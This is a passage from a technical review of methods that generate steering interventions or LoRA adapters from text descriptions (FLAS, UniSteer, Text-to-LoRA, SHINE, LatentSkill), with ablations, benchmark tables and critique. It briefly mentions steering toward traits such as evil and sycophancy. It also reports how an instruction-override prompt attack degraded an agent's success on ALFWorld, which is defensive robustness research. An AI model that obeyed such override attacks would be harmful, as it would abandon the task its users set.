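The full loss is L_LM + 0.1 · L_div, where L_LM is the language-modeling loss. The penalty adds 0.1 if all concepts share a direction and nothing if their directions are at right angles. It can't go far below zero, because the average cosine among m vectors is at least −1/(m − 1), or about −0.03 for a batch of 32 examples with 32 concepts. The penalty therefore pushes concepts towards right angles with each other rather than into opposite directions. It also treats all pairs alike, so it separates "numerical references or identifiers" as strongly from number formatting,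 a related concept, as from friendship, an unrelated one.

On held-out concepts with the smaller Gemma, removing the penalty lowers the AxBench score from 1.015 to 0.932 at T = 2, and the loss is much larger at higher strengths. Without the penalty, the concept score levels off near 1.05 at about T = 1.5 and then declines, while with it the score keeps rising to 1.33 at T = 4. Fluency at T = 4 is around 0.2 without the penalty and 0.85 with it. Even 0.85 is poor on a scale from 0 to 2, so the paper's claim that performance stays stable from T = 0.5 to T = 4 is generous at the upper end.

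### What each part contributes

Jin and colleagues trained variants of FLAS and tested them on the same 100 held-out concepts, with ten user prompts each, on the smaller Gemma at T = 2.

| Variant | AxBench score |
|---|---|
| Standard FLAS (three steps, one FlowBlock) | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Four steps | 0.981 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| Three FlowBlocks | 0.996 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
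| No self-attention | 0.969 |
| No MLP | 0.955 |
| No cross-attention | 0.109 |
| Random initial weights | 0.968 |

The 95% confidence interval for standard FLAS runs from 0.968 to 1.060. It accounts for variation across test concepts but not across training runs, so the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

Without cross-attention, the description can't affect the velocity, so FLAS has to make the same kind of push for every concept. Its score then, 0.109, is roughly what an intervention can achieve without information about the concept. If removing the diversity penalty had caused a complete collapse into one direction, the score would have fallen to about that level, but FLAS still scored 0.932. The language-modeling loss evidently does train the FlowBlock to distinguish concepts eventually, though less well than when the penalty is included.

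The drop to 0.837 with one step is the paper's main evidence that steering needs several steps, but the drop could have other causes. A one-step flow computes its only velocity at t = 0, so the FlowBlock gets no information about T and must use the same velocity for every strength from 0.5 to 2. With more steps, the later values of t depend on T, so the FlowBlock can adjust the velocity to the strength. More steps also add computation, since each one passes the activations through the block again. A one-step model with three FlowBlocks, trained at a fixed T, would be a fairer comparison.

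Taking multiple steps accounts for less than half of FLAS's lead over HyperSteer. HyperSteer scored 0.608 on held-out concepts with this base model. One-step FLAS scored 0.229 higher, and using three steps added another 0.178. The comparison is rough because the HyperSteer score comes from its own paper, which used a different sample of concepts. Still, it suggests that giving each token its own displacement, or the diversity penalty, may matter more than the shape of the path.

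Self-attention contributes little. By layer 20, each activation already carries information from earlier tokens, which may be enough for the FlowBlock to compute a good velocity without comparing positions again. Scores don't follow a clear pattern across layers. Steering at layer 10 scored 1.044, but steering at layer 15 scored only 0.946.

The steered text can be good. When a user asked how to care for a wooden table and the concept was number formatting, FLAS numbered the steps and recommended oiling the wood every three to six months. The judge gave this answer full marks for concept and relevance. But when the question was about Nietzsche's influence and the concept was numerical references, FLAS invented a "High-Impact-Recall-Source" framework with identifiers such as "A10B5". The answer still scored 1.2 because no part of the AxBench score measures accuracy.

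### Do activations really follow curved paths?

Jin and colleagues recorded the ten-step model's activations after every step and averaged them over 40 generated tokens. They then projected the displacements onto a few principal components, the directions in which the displacements vary most. Paths for different concepts started in a shared direction, turned sharply, and then moved into separate regions. With a larger T, they moved further into those regions.

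Cosine similarities between the steps support this picture. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps had similarities above 0.7 with each other but below 0.25 with the early steps, so the direction turned by more than about 76 degrees between the early and late steps.

The token analysis used the standard three-step model and measured each token's total displacement. The average cosine between the displacements of two tokens in the same text was 0.294, with a standard deviation of 0.133. A fixed vector would give exactly 1. Nearby tokens moved more similarly than distant ones, and prompt tokens and generated tokens formed two partly separate groups.

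The displacements still have something in common. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of 0. If each displacement were the sum of a shared vector and an unrelated part specific to the token, a cosine of 0.294 would mean the shared vector made up about 29% of the squared length.

Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved, multi-step interventions that vary by token. The evidence is strongest for variation by token, because the base model receives those different displacements. The evidence for curvature is weaker, because layer 21 receives only the endpoint of a path, and a straight jump to the same endpoint would produce exactly the same text. The curve shows how the FlowBlock computes the endpoint, and it need not follow any curved structure in Gemma's activations.

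The diversity penalty could have helped create the bend. It pushes concepts apart only at the last step, so the early steps can still share a direction, as they do in the observed paths. Comparing these paths with those from a model trained without the penalty would show how much of the bend the penalty causes.

Evidence about the geometry must come from outside the steering network. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats the choice of path as a choice of how to measure distance between activations. The shortest path is a straight line if all directions count equally, but it may curve if distance is based on naturally occurring activations or outputs. FLAS's loss contains no such measure and has no term that encourages the intermediate points to resemble natural activations.

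*Curveball Steering* (2026) used artificial activations lying on spheres and found that nonlinear steering beat straight-line steering when the curvature was high. In real models, whether curvature matters may depend on the concept. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained one weight adapter on many concepts and compared the average displacement it caused with a difference-in-means vector for each concept. The two agreed well for changes of language or output format and less well for concepts such as the framing of an argument.

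Making the velocity depend on the activation may also weaken steering on prompts that aren't in English. Yang and colleagues retrained FLAS on 500 concepts and tested it on user prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma, FLAS raised the concept mark over the unsteered model by 1.061 in English but by only 0.465 in the other languages. The FlowBlock may not have learned suitable velocities for the activations that foreign-language prompts produce. But HyperSteer also uses the base model's activations, and its gain in the concept mark was about 0.8 both in English and in the other languages, so dependence on activations can't be the whole explanation.

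### FLAS on Qwen

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to check that FLAS also works on models other than Gemma. FLAS scored 0.960 on the held-out concepts. They call this substantially better than prompting, but they compare it with a prompting score of 0.762 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

Prompting results on Gemma are a poor guide to how well prompting works on Qwen. When Jafari and colleagues ran AxBench's prompting method on both models, it scored 1.05 overall on Gemma and 1.53 on Qwen3-4B, with average concept marks of 0.74 and 1.40. These overall scores aren't comparable with those for FLAS, because they match the harmonic mean of the three average marks, whereas AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. The difference between the two models is still large enough to matter. The Qwen result for FLAS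 shows that the method carries over to another model family, but not that it beats prompting there.

### UniSteer learns what activations look like

Shi and colleagues designed UniSteer because most steering methods need a separate vector or module for each behavior, which also makes it hard to combine several requirements. UniSteer is a single network that learns what activations typically look like under a given description, for example when the text is sycophantic or mentions measurements. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a related network, a diffusion model (the kind used to generate images) trained on a language model's activations. It can move a steered activation back towards what is typical, which helps because unnatural activations make a model's text less fluent.

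The training data consists of activations recorded from response tokens as the base model runs over existing texts. Each activation has a description derived from the text's label, such as "Be evil." The corpus has about 270,000 source examples, including AxBench's 500-concept set, conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, examples of character traits, and instructions with several constraints. A frozen text-embedding model encodes the description, and the flow network receives this encoding along with the layer number and token position.

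The training method, flow matching, teaches the network to turn random noise into activations. In each training step, it takes a noise vector a₀ and a real activation a₁ and picks a random point on the straight line between them:

a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁

The network takes a_t, t and the description as input and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the velocity a₁ − a₀. If the noise were (−1, 0) and the activation (3, 2), the halfway point would be (1, 1) and the correct velocity (4, 2). Many training lines from noise to activations pass near any given point, so the network learns their average velocity, and the resulting flow can curve even though each line is straight. Following the flow from noise at t = 0 to t = 1 produces an activation typical of texts that fit the description.

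FLAS learns from what the steered model would write, and its gradient passes back through the base model. UniSteer's training never runs the base model with a steered activation. It learns what activations look like while the model processes text that already contains a concept, and assumes that similar activations will make the model produce that concept. DiffMean relies on the same assumption, which may not hold. However, UniSteer's loss directly rewards realistic activations, while FLAS's does so only to the extent that unrealistic ones make the text worse.

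### Editing by partial inversion

UniSteer edits the base model's activation rather than replacing it with a newly generated one, which would lose the activation's information about the user prompt. It starts from the activation at t = 1 and follows the flow back to τ = 1 − λ under a source condition, which describes the activation as it is. It then returns to t = 1 under the target condition. The activation is unchanged when λ = 0 and goes all the way back to noise when λ = 1.

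As a simplified example, suppose the velocity is always (2, 0) under the source condition and (2, 1) under the target condition, and λ = 0.5. An activation at (3, 2) moves back to (2, 2) and then forward to (3, 2.5). The edit adds (0, 0.5), which is λ times the difference between the two velocities. With constant velocities, partial inversion again just adds a fixed vector. In a trained flow, the velocity varies with the activation, so the edit does too.

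Shi and colleagues strengthen the edit with classifier-free guidance. During training, they sometimes replace the description with an empty one, so the network learns a velocity without a condition as well. At test time, the usual form of guidance exaggerates the difference between the two:

v = v(no condition) + w · [v(description) − v(no condition)]

With w = 1, this is the velocity the network learned for the description. For AxBench, Shi and colleagues tried values of w from 50 to 70. If a description changes the velocity by (0, 0.1), a w of 60 increases that change to (0, 6). An activation pushed this hard may no longer resemble the natural activations the network learned from.

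The settings also vary by task. The inversion goes back to τ = 0.4 for AxBench, to 0.5 for persona traits and truthfulness, and only to 0.9 for instructions with several constraints. Shi and colleagues tuned w for each benchmark and base model, whereas FLAS used one value of T throughout. An AxBench edit takes 30 Euler steps back and 30 forward, whereas FLAS takes three.

### Several conditions at once

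The obvious way to combine two requirements is to add their steering vectors, but the vectors can interfere with each other. UniSteer instead puts all the requirements in one description, such as a request for a concise, harmless response that ends with a given phrase. Its training data includes examples with merged descriptions, so it can learn how to combine requirements.

Different requirements may apply to different parts of a response. Shi and colleagues compared UniSteer's edits with a difference-in-means vector for a constraint on how the response must begin. Edits to the opening tokens aligned with the vector more closely than edits in the middle or at the end. UniSteer receives the token position as an input, so it could have learned this pattern directly from the training examples.

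UniSteer's gains in meeting several constraints at once are small. The table below shows its results on three base models, with the best result among four other steering methods in parentheses. RECAST is a benchmark of instructions with up to five or ten constraints, scored by the percentage of responses that meet every constraint a program can check.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
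|---|---|---|---|
| Persona traits (0–100) | 72.0 (67.3) | 77.7 (54.7) | 81.8 (80.7) |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 68.0 (72.5) | 71.4 (73.9) | 90.8 (87.7) |
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.36 (0.42) | 0.74 (0.56) | 0.68 (0.60) |
| RECAST, five constraints (%) | 14.7 (14.5) | 12.9 (13.7) | 21.5 (21.3) |
| RECAST, ten constraints (%) | 6.8 (5.8) | 6.6 (5.2) | 13.1 (11.5) |

The RECAST prompts already state the constraints, so UniSteer is used here in addition to ordinary prompting. On the largest model, it raised the share of responses that met every constraint from 10.4% to 13.1% with ten constraints, but the share stayed at 21.5% with five. Shi and colleagues suggest that editing activations can disturb a model that already follows its instructions.

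UniSteer does best on persona traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The persona score counts only responses rated above 40 out of 100 for coherence, so incoherent responses don't lower it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are both true and informative, UniSteer improved on the unsteered model every time, but another method beat it on the two smaller models.

On AxBench, UniSteer beat the other methods on both Qwen models, although those methods had been fitted to each concept's own examples. The test covered only ten concepts, with ten prompts each. UniSteer's scores can't be compared with FLAS's 1.015 because the base models differ. Shi and colleagues also designed the training mixture to cover every family of attributes in the benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about how UniSteer handles unfamiliar kinds of concept.

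The same network can classify text. UniSteer moves an activation partway back along the flow and then forward again under one label, such as "toxic", repeats this with the other label, and chooses the label that reconstructs the activation better. This identified toxic text with 80% to 85% accuracy on the three models. An exact flow would return to its starting point under any label, so the differences in reconstruction must come largely from the errors of the Euler steps.

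### The same approach in image generation

*HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) applies a generator to models that make images from text. CLIP, a network that represents text and images in a shared space, encodes sentences describing a concept such as "Ukiyo-e". A small MLP turns the encoding into a scale and a shift for each of the image model's activations at the chosen layers. Training reduces the distance between the distribution of steered activations and the distribution of activations the image model has when the prompt itself asks for the concept. The training signal comes from activations, as in UniSteer, but the image model runs with the intervention in place.

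HyperTransport induced 167 held-out concepts as well as LinEAS, which optimizes a separate intervention for each concept. It needed 0.26 seconds per concept on one image model and 0.08 on the other, while LinEAS needed 936 and 543 seconds. In these tests, HyperTransport received the average encoding of 32 sentences for each concept, which is more than a short description.

Nineteen people also compared HyperTransport's images with images made by prompting. When judging which image showed the concept better, they chose HyperTransport's in 95 comparisons, the prompted one in 40, and both or neither in 150. Prompting was better at preserving the user's original request. The judges found 58% of prompted images faithful to it on one model and 52% on the other, compared with 44% and 40% for HyperTransport.

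## Text-to-LoRA and other generators of low-rank weight updates

HyperSteer, FLAS and UniSteer change activations. Another group of generators turns a text into a low-rank adapter, which changes the base model's weights, usually at every layer. Every adapted matrix adds BAx to its usual output, so the effect on each token depends on the input x. FLAS also changes each token's activations differently, but its own network has to keep running while the base model generates text. An adapter can be merged into the weights, after which the model runs as fast as before.

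These generators also differ from HyperSteer in purpose. HyperSteer is trained on responses that bring in a concept regardless of what the user asked. Adapter generators are mostly trained on tasks with correct answers, on documents, or on skills, which are written procedures for AI agents. Researchers usually evaluate them by how many questions the model answers correctly or how many tasks it completes.

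### Early generators

Generating adapters from descriptions goes back at least to Hypter, which Ye and Ren (2021) introduced in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*. Hypter generates adapters for BART, a text-to-text model. These adapters are small two-layer networks inserted into each transformer layer, an older design than LoRA. BART still received the description in its input, so the experiment measured what an adapter adds to a prompt. The share of unseen tasks that the larger BART solved with an average F1 score above 90% rose only from 3.98% to 4.43%. In *HyperTuning*, Phang, Mao and colleagues (2022) gave the task information only to the generator, which read up to 16 examples of a task and produced a LoRA or a set of prefix vectors for a frozen T5 model. They also tried task definitions without examples. On unseen tasks, the LoRAs generated from definitions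 scored 34.9 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 40.6 for a T5 that was fully fine-tuned on the training tasks and had the definition in its input. Adding two examples to the generator's input raised the LoRAs' score to 42.0, so evidently either the definitions alone lacked useful information or the generator failed to extract it.

### How Text-to-LoRA builds an adapter

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI, 2025) generates adapters from a description alone. Its main base model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. In each layer, rank-8 adapters modify the matrices that compute the attention queries and values. The query matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers. The value matrix has only 1,024 outputs, so its adapter has 40,960. The total across all layers is 3,407,872, or 832 times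 the length of a steering vector for the same model.

Text-to-LoRA generates these numbers in pieces:

1. A frozen text encoder turns the description into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a trained linear layer reduces it to 64.
2. The generator appends 32 numbers for the type of matrix (query or value) and 32 for the layer. It learns these module and layer embeddings during training.
3. The resulting 128 numbers go through a series of MLP blocks, and an output layer produces the part of the adapter for that matrix in that layer.

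The same MLP blocks process all 64 combinations of layer and matrix in one batch, so generating the whole adapter takes one forward pass.

Most of the generator's parameters are in its output layer. Charakorn and colleagues therefore tried three output sizes, which they call L, M and S. The two smaller versions need extra learned embeddings to specify whether to produce part of A or B, and the smallest also needs one for the rank.

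| Version | Output for each batch entry | Batch entries per adapter | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | A and B | 64 | 55.3 million |
| M | A or B | 128 | 34.3 million |
| S | one of the eight ranks of A or B | 1,024 | 4.9 million |

Even L has only about 2% as many trainable parameters as HyperSteer's generator for the smaller Gemma. One reason is that Text-to-LoRA uses an existing encoder to process the description, without training it. The choice of encoder seems to matter little. With Mistral itself as the encoder, the average score on unseen benchmarks was 65.6, compared with 65.9 for the standard encoder.

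### Training on tasks

The training data comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, such as finding the kth largest number in a list or deciding whether a passage makes sense. Charakorn and colleagues started with 500 tasks, set aside 11 for validation and removed 10 that overlapped with their test benchmarks, which left 479 for training.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the task descriptions after seeing a few questions and answers from each task, and training used 128 descriptions per task. A generator trained on the collection's own task definitions scored 66.5 on the unseen benchmarks, compared with 67.7 for the one trained on GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. The paper suggests that the definitions, which many people wrote, may be too inconsistent in style and detail.

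End-to-end training works as it does for HyperSteer, except that the hypernetwork generates an adapter instead of a steering vector. The loss is higher when the adapted base model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer for a task example.

The alternative is to train a separate LoRA for each task and train the generator to copy its weights, with the average absolute error as the loss. Copying works well for a few known tasks. When Charakorn and colleagues trained generators to copy the adapters for nine benchmarks, the generated adapters averaged between 73.0 and 73.5, while the originals averaged 73.3. With all 479 tasks, the copies were much less exact and kept only about 65% of the originals' performance.

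### Scores on unseen benchmarks

Charakorn and colleagues' main test used ten benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, reading, math word problems and Python programming. They generated adapters from three descriptions of each benchmark and averaged the results. The most informative comparison is with a multi-task adapter, a single LoRA trained on all 479 tasks, which uses no description and is the same for every benchmark.

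| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.8 | 73.2 | 60.7 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 61.0 | 74.4 | 63.6 |
| Description in the prompt | 60.6 | 75.9 | 63.6* |
| Multi-task adapter | 66.3 | 76.5 | 65.2* |
| Text-to-LoRA, version L | 67.7 | 76.9 | 66.4* |

*With examples in the prompt as well.

On Mistral, Text-to-LoRA beats putting the description in the prompt by 7.1 points. The multi-task adapter, which doesn't use a description, beats the same baseline by 5.7 points. About 80% of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on many tasks, and the other 1.4 points from fitting the adapter to the task. More than half of those 1.4 points come from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, where the score rises from 68.0 to 75.5. Text-to-LoRA does slightly worse than the multi-task adapter on the math word problems and on one of the two programming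 benchmarks.

On Llama, the lead is only 0.4 points over the multi-task adapter and 1.0 over the prompted description. A multi-task adapter with the description in its prompt would be a better baseline than either, but the paper's tables don't include one. The Gemma results are hard to interpret because the scores with and without the description in the prompt are identical on all ten benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

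Charakorn and colleagues also tested a generator that receives the individual question instead of a task description. They built it on their own architecture, following an earlier method called Hyperdecoders, and it scored 67.3 on Mistral. The question alone was therefore almost as useful to a generator as a task description. This makes sense for benchmarks, where the type of task is usually clear from the question, as with a math word problem. *MoEGen* (2026) extends this approach by combining learned codes according to the input and generating the adapter from the result.

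HyperSteer benefited much more from access to the user prompt, possibly because an adapter's update, BAx, already varies with the input, while a fixed vector doesn't.

The benchmarks are new to the generator, but most resemble its training tasks. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that both consist largely of multiple-choice questions and that some topics overlap. Programming is a better test because none of the training tasks required writing code. Text-to-LoRA raised Mistral's score on MBPP, a set of Python problems, from 43.1 to 51.9. But averaging the weights of the separately trained LoRAs gave 47.1, so nearly half of the increase was possible without any information about programming.

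A LoRA trained on a benchmark's own examples still scores higher on average than one generated by Text-to-LoRA, at 73.3 against 70.8 on the nine benchmarks that allow the comparison. The averages are close partly because the differences cancel out. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best ending for a passage, the trained LoRA scores 92.6 and the generated one 66.5. On two other benchmarks, the trained LoRA overfits and the generated one leads by more than 12 points.

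More training tasks help the larger versions. When Charakorn and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 64 to 479 and trained proportionally longer, the L version's average score rose from 66.0 to 67.7. The S version scored best with 256 tasks and then declined, perhaps because it was too small to benefit from more.

The paper also estimates the computation needed to process one question. Text-to-LoRA takes about 0.86 teraFLOPs, including encoding the description and generating the adapter, while prompting with three examples takes 4.18. Prompting with the description, which is much shorter, would take about 1.45 teraFLOPs under the paper's formula and assumed lengths (48 tokens for the description and 64 for the question). Text-to-LoRA uses about 40% less than that, but the saving would shrink if the software cached the computation for the description and reused it for later questions.

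### Poor and mismatched descriptions

Charakorn and colleagues tested how much the description matters by varying the text given to the generators that had learned to copy nine benchmark adapters. The scores below are averages over the three versions.

| Description | Average score |
|---|---|
| Used in training | 73.3 |
| New wording for the same task | 72.2 |
| Random characters or words | 63.5 |
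| Taken from a different task | 51.4 |

New wording lowers the average by only about one point. A description of the wrong task lowers it far more than a meaningless one such as "dogs;cats;bananas;" does, and leaves it below the base model's. The exception is the S version, which does slightly worse with the meaningless description. A clear description of the wrong task probably makes the generator produce an adapter that pushes the base model towards the wrong kind of answer, while a meaningless one may produce a less specific adapter. All these generators had learned only nine adapters, so the results show how reliably a description selects a known adapter, but provide less evidence about how the generators trained end to end on 479 tasks would respond.

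The paper also compares a vague description with more specific ones on a problem that involves adding up the sheep in three cities. Mistral correctly found that the cities had 160, 80 and 20 sheep but gave the total as 240. It made the same mistake with an adapter generated from "solve this task please". With an adapter generated from a description of mathematical reasoning, it reached the correct total of 260. It also reached 260 when the description mentioned programming as well, but it set out its reasoning as a numbered list.

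The different layout suggests that a description can influence an answer's style as well as its accuracy, and influencing style is closer to the purpose of steering. But this is a single example that Charakorn and colleagues chose, and they don't measure how often the style of an answer follows the description.

### Why copying adapters generalizes worse

On unseen benchmarks, the generators trained to copy LoRAs averaged 61.8, only slightly better than putting the description in the prompt. Those trained end to end for roughly the same time averaged 66.3. For HyperSteer, Sun and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of training, though their test was small.

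Charakorn and colleagues argue that a generator trained to copy adapters can handle new tasks only if similar tasks have similar adapters, because it could then place a new adapter near those of related tasks. To check this, they compared three benchmark adapters with the 479 training adapters. The similarity between two task descriptions had almost no correlation with the similarity between the adapters' weights (between −0.01 and 0.01). But adapters from tasks with descriptions similar to the benchmark's tended to perform somewhat better on it, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.27. Adapters could therefore have related effects without having similar weights in A and B.

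One reason is that different matrices can produce exactly the same update. For example, reversing the sign of every number in both B and A leaves the product BA unchanged. Suppose the adapters for two similar tasks make the same update, but one is stored as (B, A) and the other as (−B, −A). A generator that receives similar descriptions for both has contradictory targets, and if it outputs their average, it outputs zeros. End-to-end training avoids this conflict because its loss depends on the model's answers, which are the same for either pair of matrices. Steering vectors don't have this problem because only one set of numbers produces a given addition to the residual stream. This may be why copying worked comparatively well for HyperSteer.

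When Charakorn and colleagues compared the products BA instead of the separate matrices, the correlations rose to between 0.17 and 0.38. This supports part of the explanation, but generators trained to match the products did no better on new tasks than those trained to match A and B separately, so the ambiguity can't account for the whole gap.

Separate training runs may also find updates that work equally well but differ even after their low-rank factors are multiplied together. The small number of targets may be another cause, since a generator trained to copy adapters has only 479 to learn from, even with many descriptions of each, while end-to-end training uses the individual questions and answers. Phang and colleagues had already given related reasons for avoiding copying, namely that it requires a training run for every task and doesn't let the tasks benefit from each other.

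*From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) still uses ready-made adapters, aligning its generator with LoRAs trained for 60 categories of task. It also pretrains the generator on ordinary text by giving it one part of a passage and having the language model predict another.

### Adapters from documents

Text-to-LoRA reduces each description to 64 numbers, which may be enough to identify math word problems but can't hold the contents of a long document. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates adapters that let a model answer questions about a text no longer in its input, such as the last page of *The Great Gatsby*. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that Text-to-LoRA can't coordinate the parts of an adapter because it uses a small MLP to produce each part separately.

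SHINE uses the base model to read the document. It adds M "memory" tokens to the end of the text, and the base model processes the whole sequence using an extra trained adapter. At each layer, SHINE keeps the vectors at the memory positions. A small transformer then processes these vectors, alternating between attention across layers and attention across memory positions. SHINE splits the transformer's output into pieces to form the matrices A and B.

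The number of memory tokens follows from the size of the adapter:

M = ⌈rD / H⌉

Here r is the rank, H is the length of each vector, and D is the sum of the input and output sizes of the adapted matrices in one layer. The brackets mean rounding up. For the matrices that Text-to-LoRA adapts in Mistral, D is 13,312, so M = 8 × 13,312 / 4,096 = 26. Over 32 layers, SHINE would keep 832 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which is as many numbers as the finished adapter contains.

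Liu and colleagues pretrained the generator on 6 billion tokens of text and then trained it on question answering. This is closer to how developers train a language model than to Text-to-LoRA's training on 479 tasks.

Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 system by Charakorn and others, also turns documents into adapters. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes its generator as a Perceiver-style encoder, a network that condenses an input of any length into a fixed number of vectors. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts each layer using information only from that layer and earlier ones, whereas SHINE also passes information back from later layers.

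### Adapters from skills

A skill is text explaining how to do some kind of work, which agents normally receive in their prompt. In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use SHINE's architecture to convert a skill into an adapter. They first train the generator so that the base model can reproduce the skill's text from the adapter alone, with extra weight on code, steps and instructions. They then train it on demonstrations of agents using skills, including long programming sessions.

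One test used ALFWorld, a text-based game with household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Qwen3-8B completed 93.4% of the tasks when the skill was supplied as an adapter and 75.9% when it was in the prompt. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B completed 90.2% with the adapter and 24.5% with the prompt.

The adapters had an advantage in these comparisons because the generator had learned from demonstrations and the prompted model hadn't. The second gap is large mainly because the prompted model did worse on average than it did with no skill. On SkillEval, a test of skill use in more realistic agent tasks, the adapters led by 0.04 to 6.4 points on the three models tested.

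*LatentSkill* includes a fairer comparison. It also uses SHINE's architecture, which it pretrains on about 171,000 skill documents and then trains on demonstrations from OpenAI's o3 model. Two of its baselines were trained on the same demonstrations but kept the skill in the prompt. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Seen split (%) | Unseen split (%) |
|---|---|---|
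| No skill | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, skill in the prompt | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| One shared LoRA, skill in the prompt | 45.0 | 47.8 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7 | 47.8 |
| SHINE | 59.3 | 61.2 |
| LatentSkill | 74.3 | 69.4 |

The fine-tuned models also had the demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone can't explain LatentSkill's lead. Its lead over SHINE probably comes from pretraining on skill documents, because the two have the same architecture and demonstrations. Text-to-LoRA does worse than the prompted skill here, but it was trained on only eight skills, compared with 479 tasks in its own paper.

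All five ALFWorld skills appear in the training demonstrations, so the "unseen" part of ALFWorld doesn't test new skills. WebShop, a simulated online store, comes closer to testing them, since training included no demonstrations from it. LatentSkill scored 23.9 out of 100 on WebShop, compared with 10.3 for the base model and 6.7 with the skill in the prompt.

Moving the skill from the prompt into adapter weights also partly protected the agent from hijacking. Under a prompt attack meant to override its instructions, the agent's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 52.9% to 8.6% with the skill in the prompt, and from 74.3% to 38.6% with the adapter.

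### Changing an adapter's strength

Users can scale a generated adapter by a coefficient α, much as they would a steering vector. Setting α to 0 removes the adapter, and setting it to 1 leaves the adapter as generated. *LatentSkill* tests nine values from 0 to 1.2.

| α | Seen split (%) | Unseen split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Best value (0.6 seen, 0.5 unseen) | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| 1.2 | 22.9 | 8.2 |

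Success peaks at about half strength and falls well below the base model's level at higher strengths. The headline result of 74.3% on the seen split equals that peak, so the strength was apparently chosen on the same tasks that produced the score. The generated adapter, like many steering vectors, therefore needs a search for the right strength. FLAS avoids that search by training with a range of strengths, and an adapter generator could perhaps do the same.

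No single value of α suits every task. On the unseen split, α = 0.6 scored about 22 percentage points lower than the best value on heating tasks and 13 points lower on cleaning tasks. Tasks on which the base model did poorly generally needed a stronger adapter.

The paper calls this continuous control, but it measures only how often the agent succeeds. Steering usually needs the strength of a trait to vary, so that a response becomes, for example, slightly more formal at a low setting and much more formal at a high one. A success rate that rises and falls with α doesn't establish that an adapter can do this.

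### How similar the generated adapters are

LatentSkill generates very similar adapters for different skills. After pretraining, their average cosine similarity was 0.982 within a domain and 0.910 between household and search skills. Both rose after training on demonstrations. If each adapter consisted of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to its domain, a cosine of 0.910 would mean that the shared part made up about 91% of the squared length. Latent Merger also found that generated adapters are more similar across documents than fine-tuned ones.

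The similarity could mean that much of a generated adapter is a general improvement across tasks. Text-to-LoRA's results fit this explanation, since one adapter for all tasks achieved most of the gain. But a small difference in weights can have a large effect on a model's behavior, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

LatentSkill's experiments on combining skills provide a more direct test. In 31 episodes, the agent had to examine an object under a lamp. It completed 21 with the adapter for that skill and 19 with an adapter for picking up and placing objects. The base model completed 16 in the main experiment. The wrong adapter provided more than half of the benefit, although with so few episodes the difference could easily be chance. The correct adapter did better in the main experiment, so the settings may also have differed between the experiments.

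The shared part causes a problem when users combine skills, because adding two complete adapters counts it twice. With this approach, the agent completed 20 of the 31 episodes. The method that worked best first divides each skill into components, such as general advice, mistakes to avoid and specific instructions. It then generates an adapter for each component and adds the adapters together, including shared components only once. With this method, the agent completed 25 episodes.

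### Updating adapters from feedback

If an adapter doesn't work, the simplest fix is to change the text and generate another. Zhao and colleagues automate this in a loop. A verifier checks the agent's solution, the skill text is revised based on the verifier's feedback, and the generator turns the new text into a new adapter. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or after a fixed number of rounds. They can also merge successful skills into one adapter over time.

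*vSFT* (2026) uses a generator to update an agent's weights repeatedly while the agent works, in response to a supervisor's spoken or written comments. The generator's input is feedback on what the agent has just done, rather than a task description as in Text-to-LoRA.

### The missing test on steering concepts

None of these experiments used AxBench's concepts or similar ones, so there is no direct comparison between generated adapters and HyperSteer or FLAS. MetaSteer trained a weight adapter on many concepts, but it used a single adapter for all of them.

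Task scores are a poor substitute for a test of concept steering because a benchmark question already contains most of the information about what to do. That is why a generator that saw only the question could nearly match Text-to-LoRA. In AxBench, the generator has to get the concept from the description, since a question about how to sew on a button gives no hint that the answer should mention proper nouns. FLAS's very low score without the description suggests that using the same intervention for every concept would be of little use there.

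The experiment would be fairly easy to set up. Each case in AxBench's training data already has a description, a user prompt and an example response, which is all Text-to-LoRA's end-to-end training needs. With the larger concept set, the generator would learn from about 16,000 concepts instead of 479 tasks. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that adapters aren't the most efficient output for a generator, and they suggest changing the base model's activations directly.

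## What counts as an unseen concept, and what the tests show

The case for a generator depends on how well it works on concepts that weren't in its training set. A concept can be unfamiliar in several ways, and some are much harder to handle than others.

The smallest change from training is a new user prompt. For example, a generator trained on the concept "references to legal terminology" might be tested on a recipe request that wasn't in its training data. A network that had only stored one intervention for each training concept could still pass this test.

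A harder test uses a new label from the same source. The researchers withhold "references to legal terminology" from training, then test the generator on it. The generator has to produce the intervention from the description, although it has seen thousands of similarly worded descriptions.

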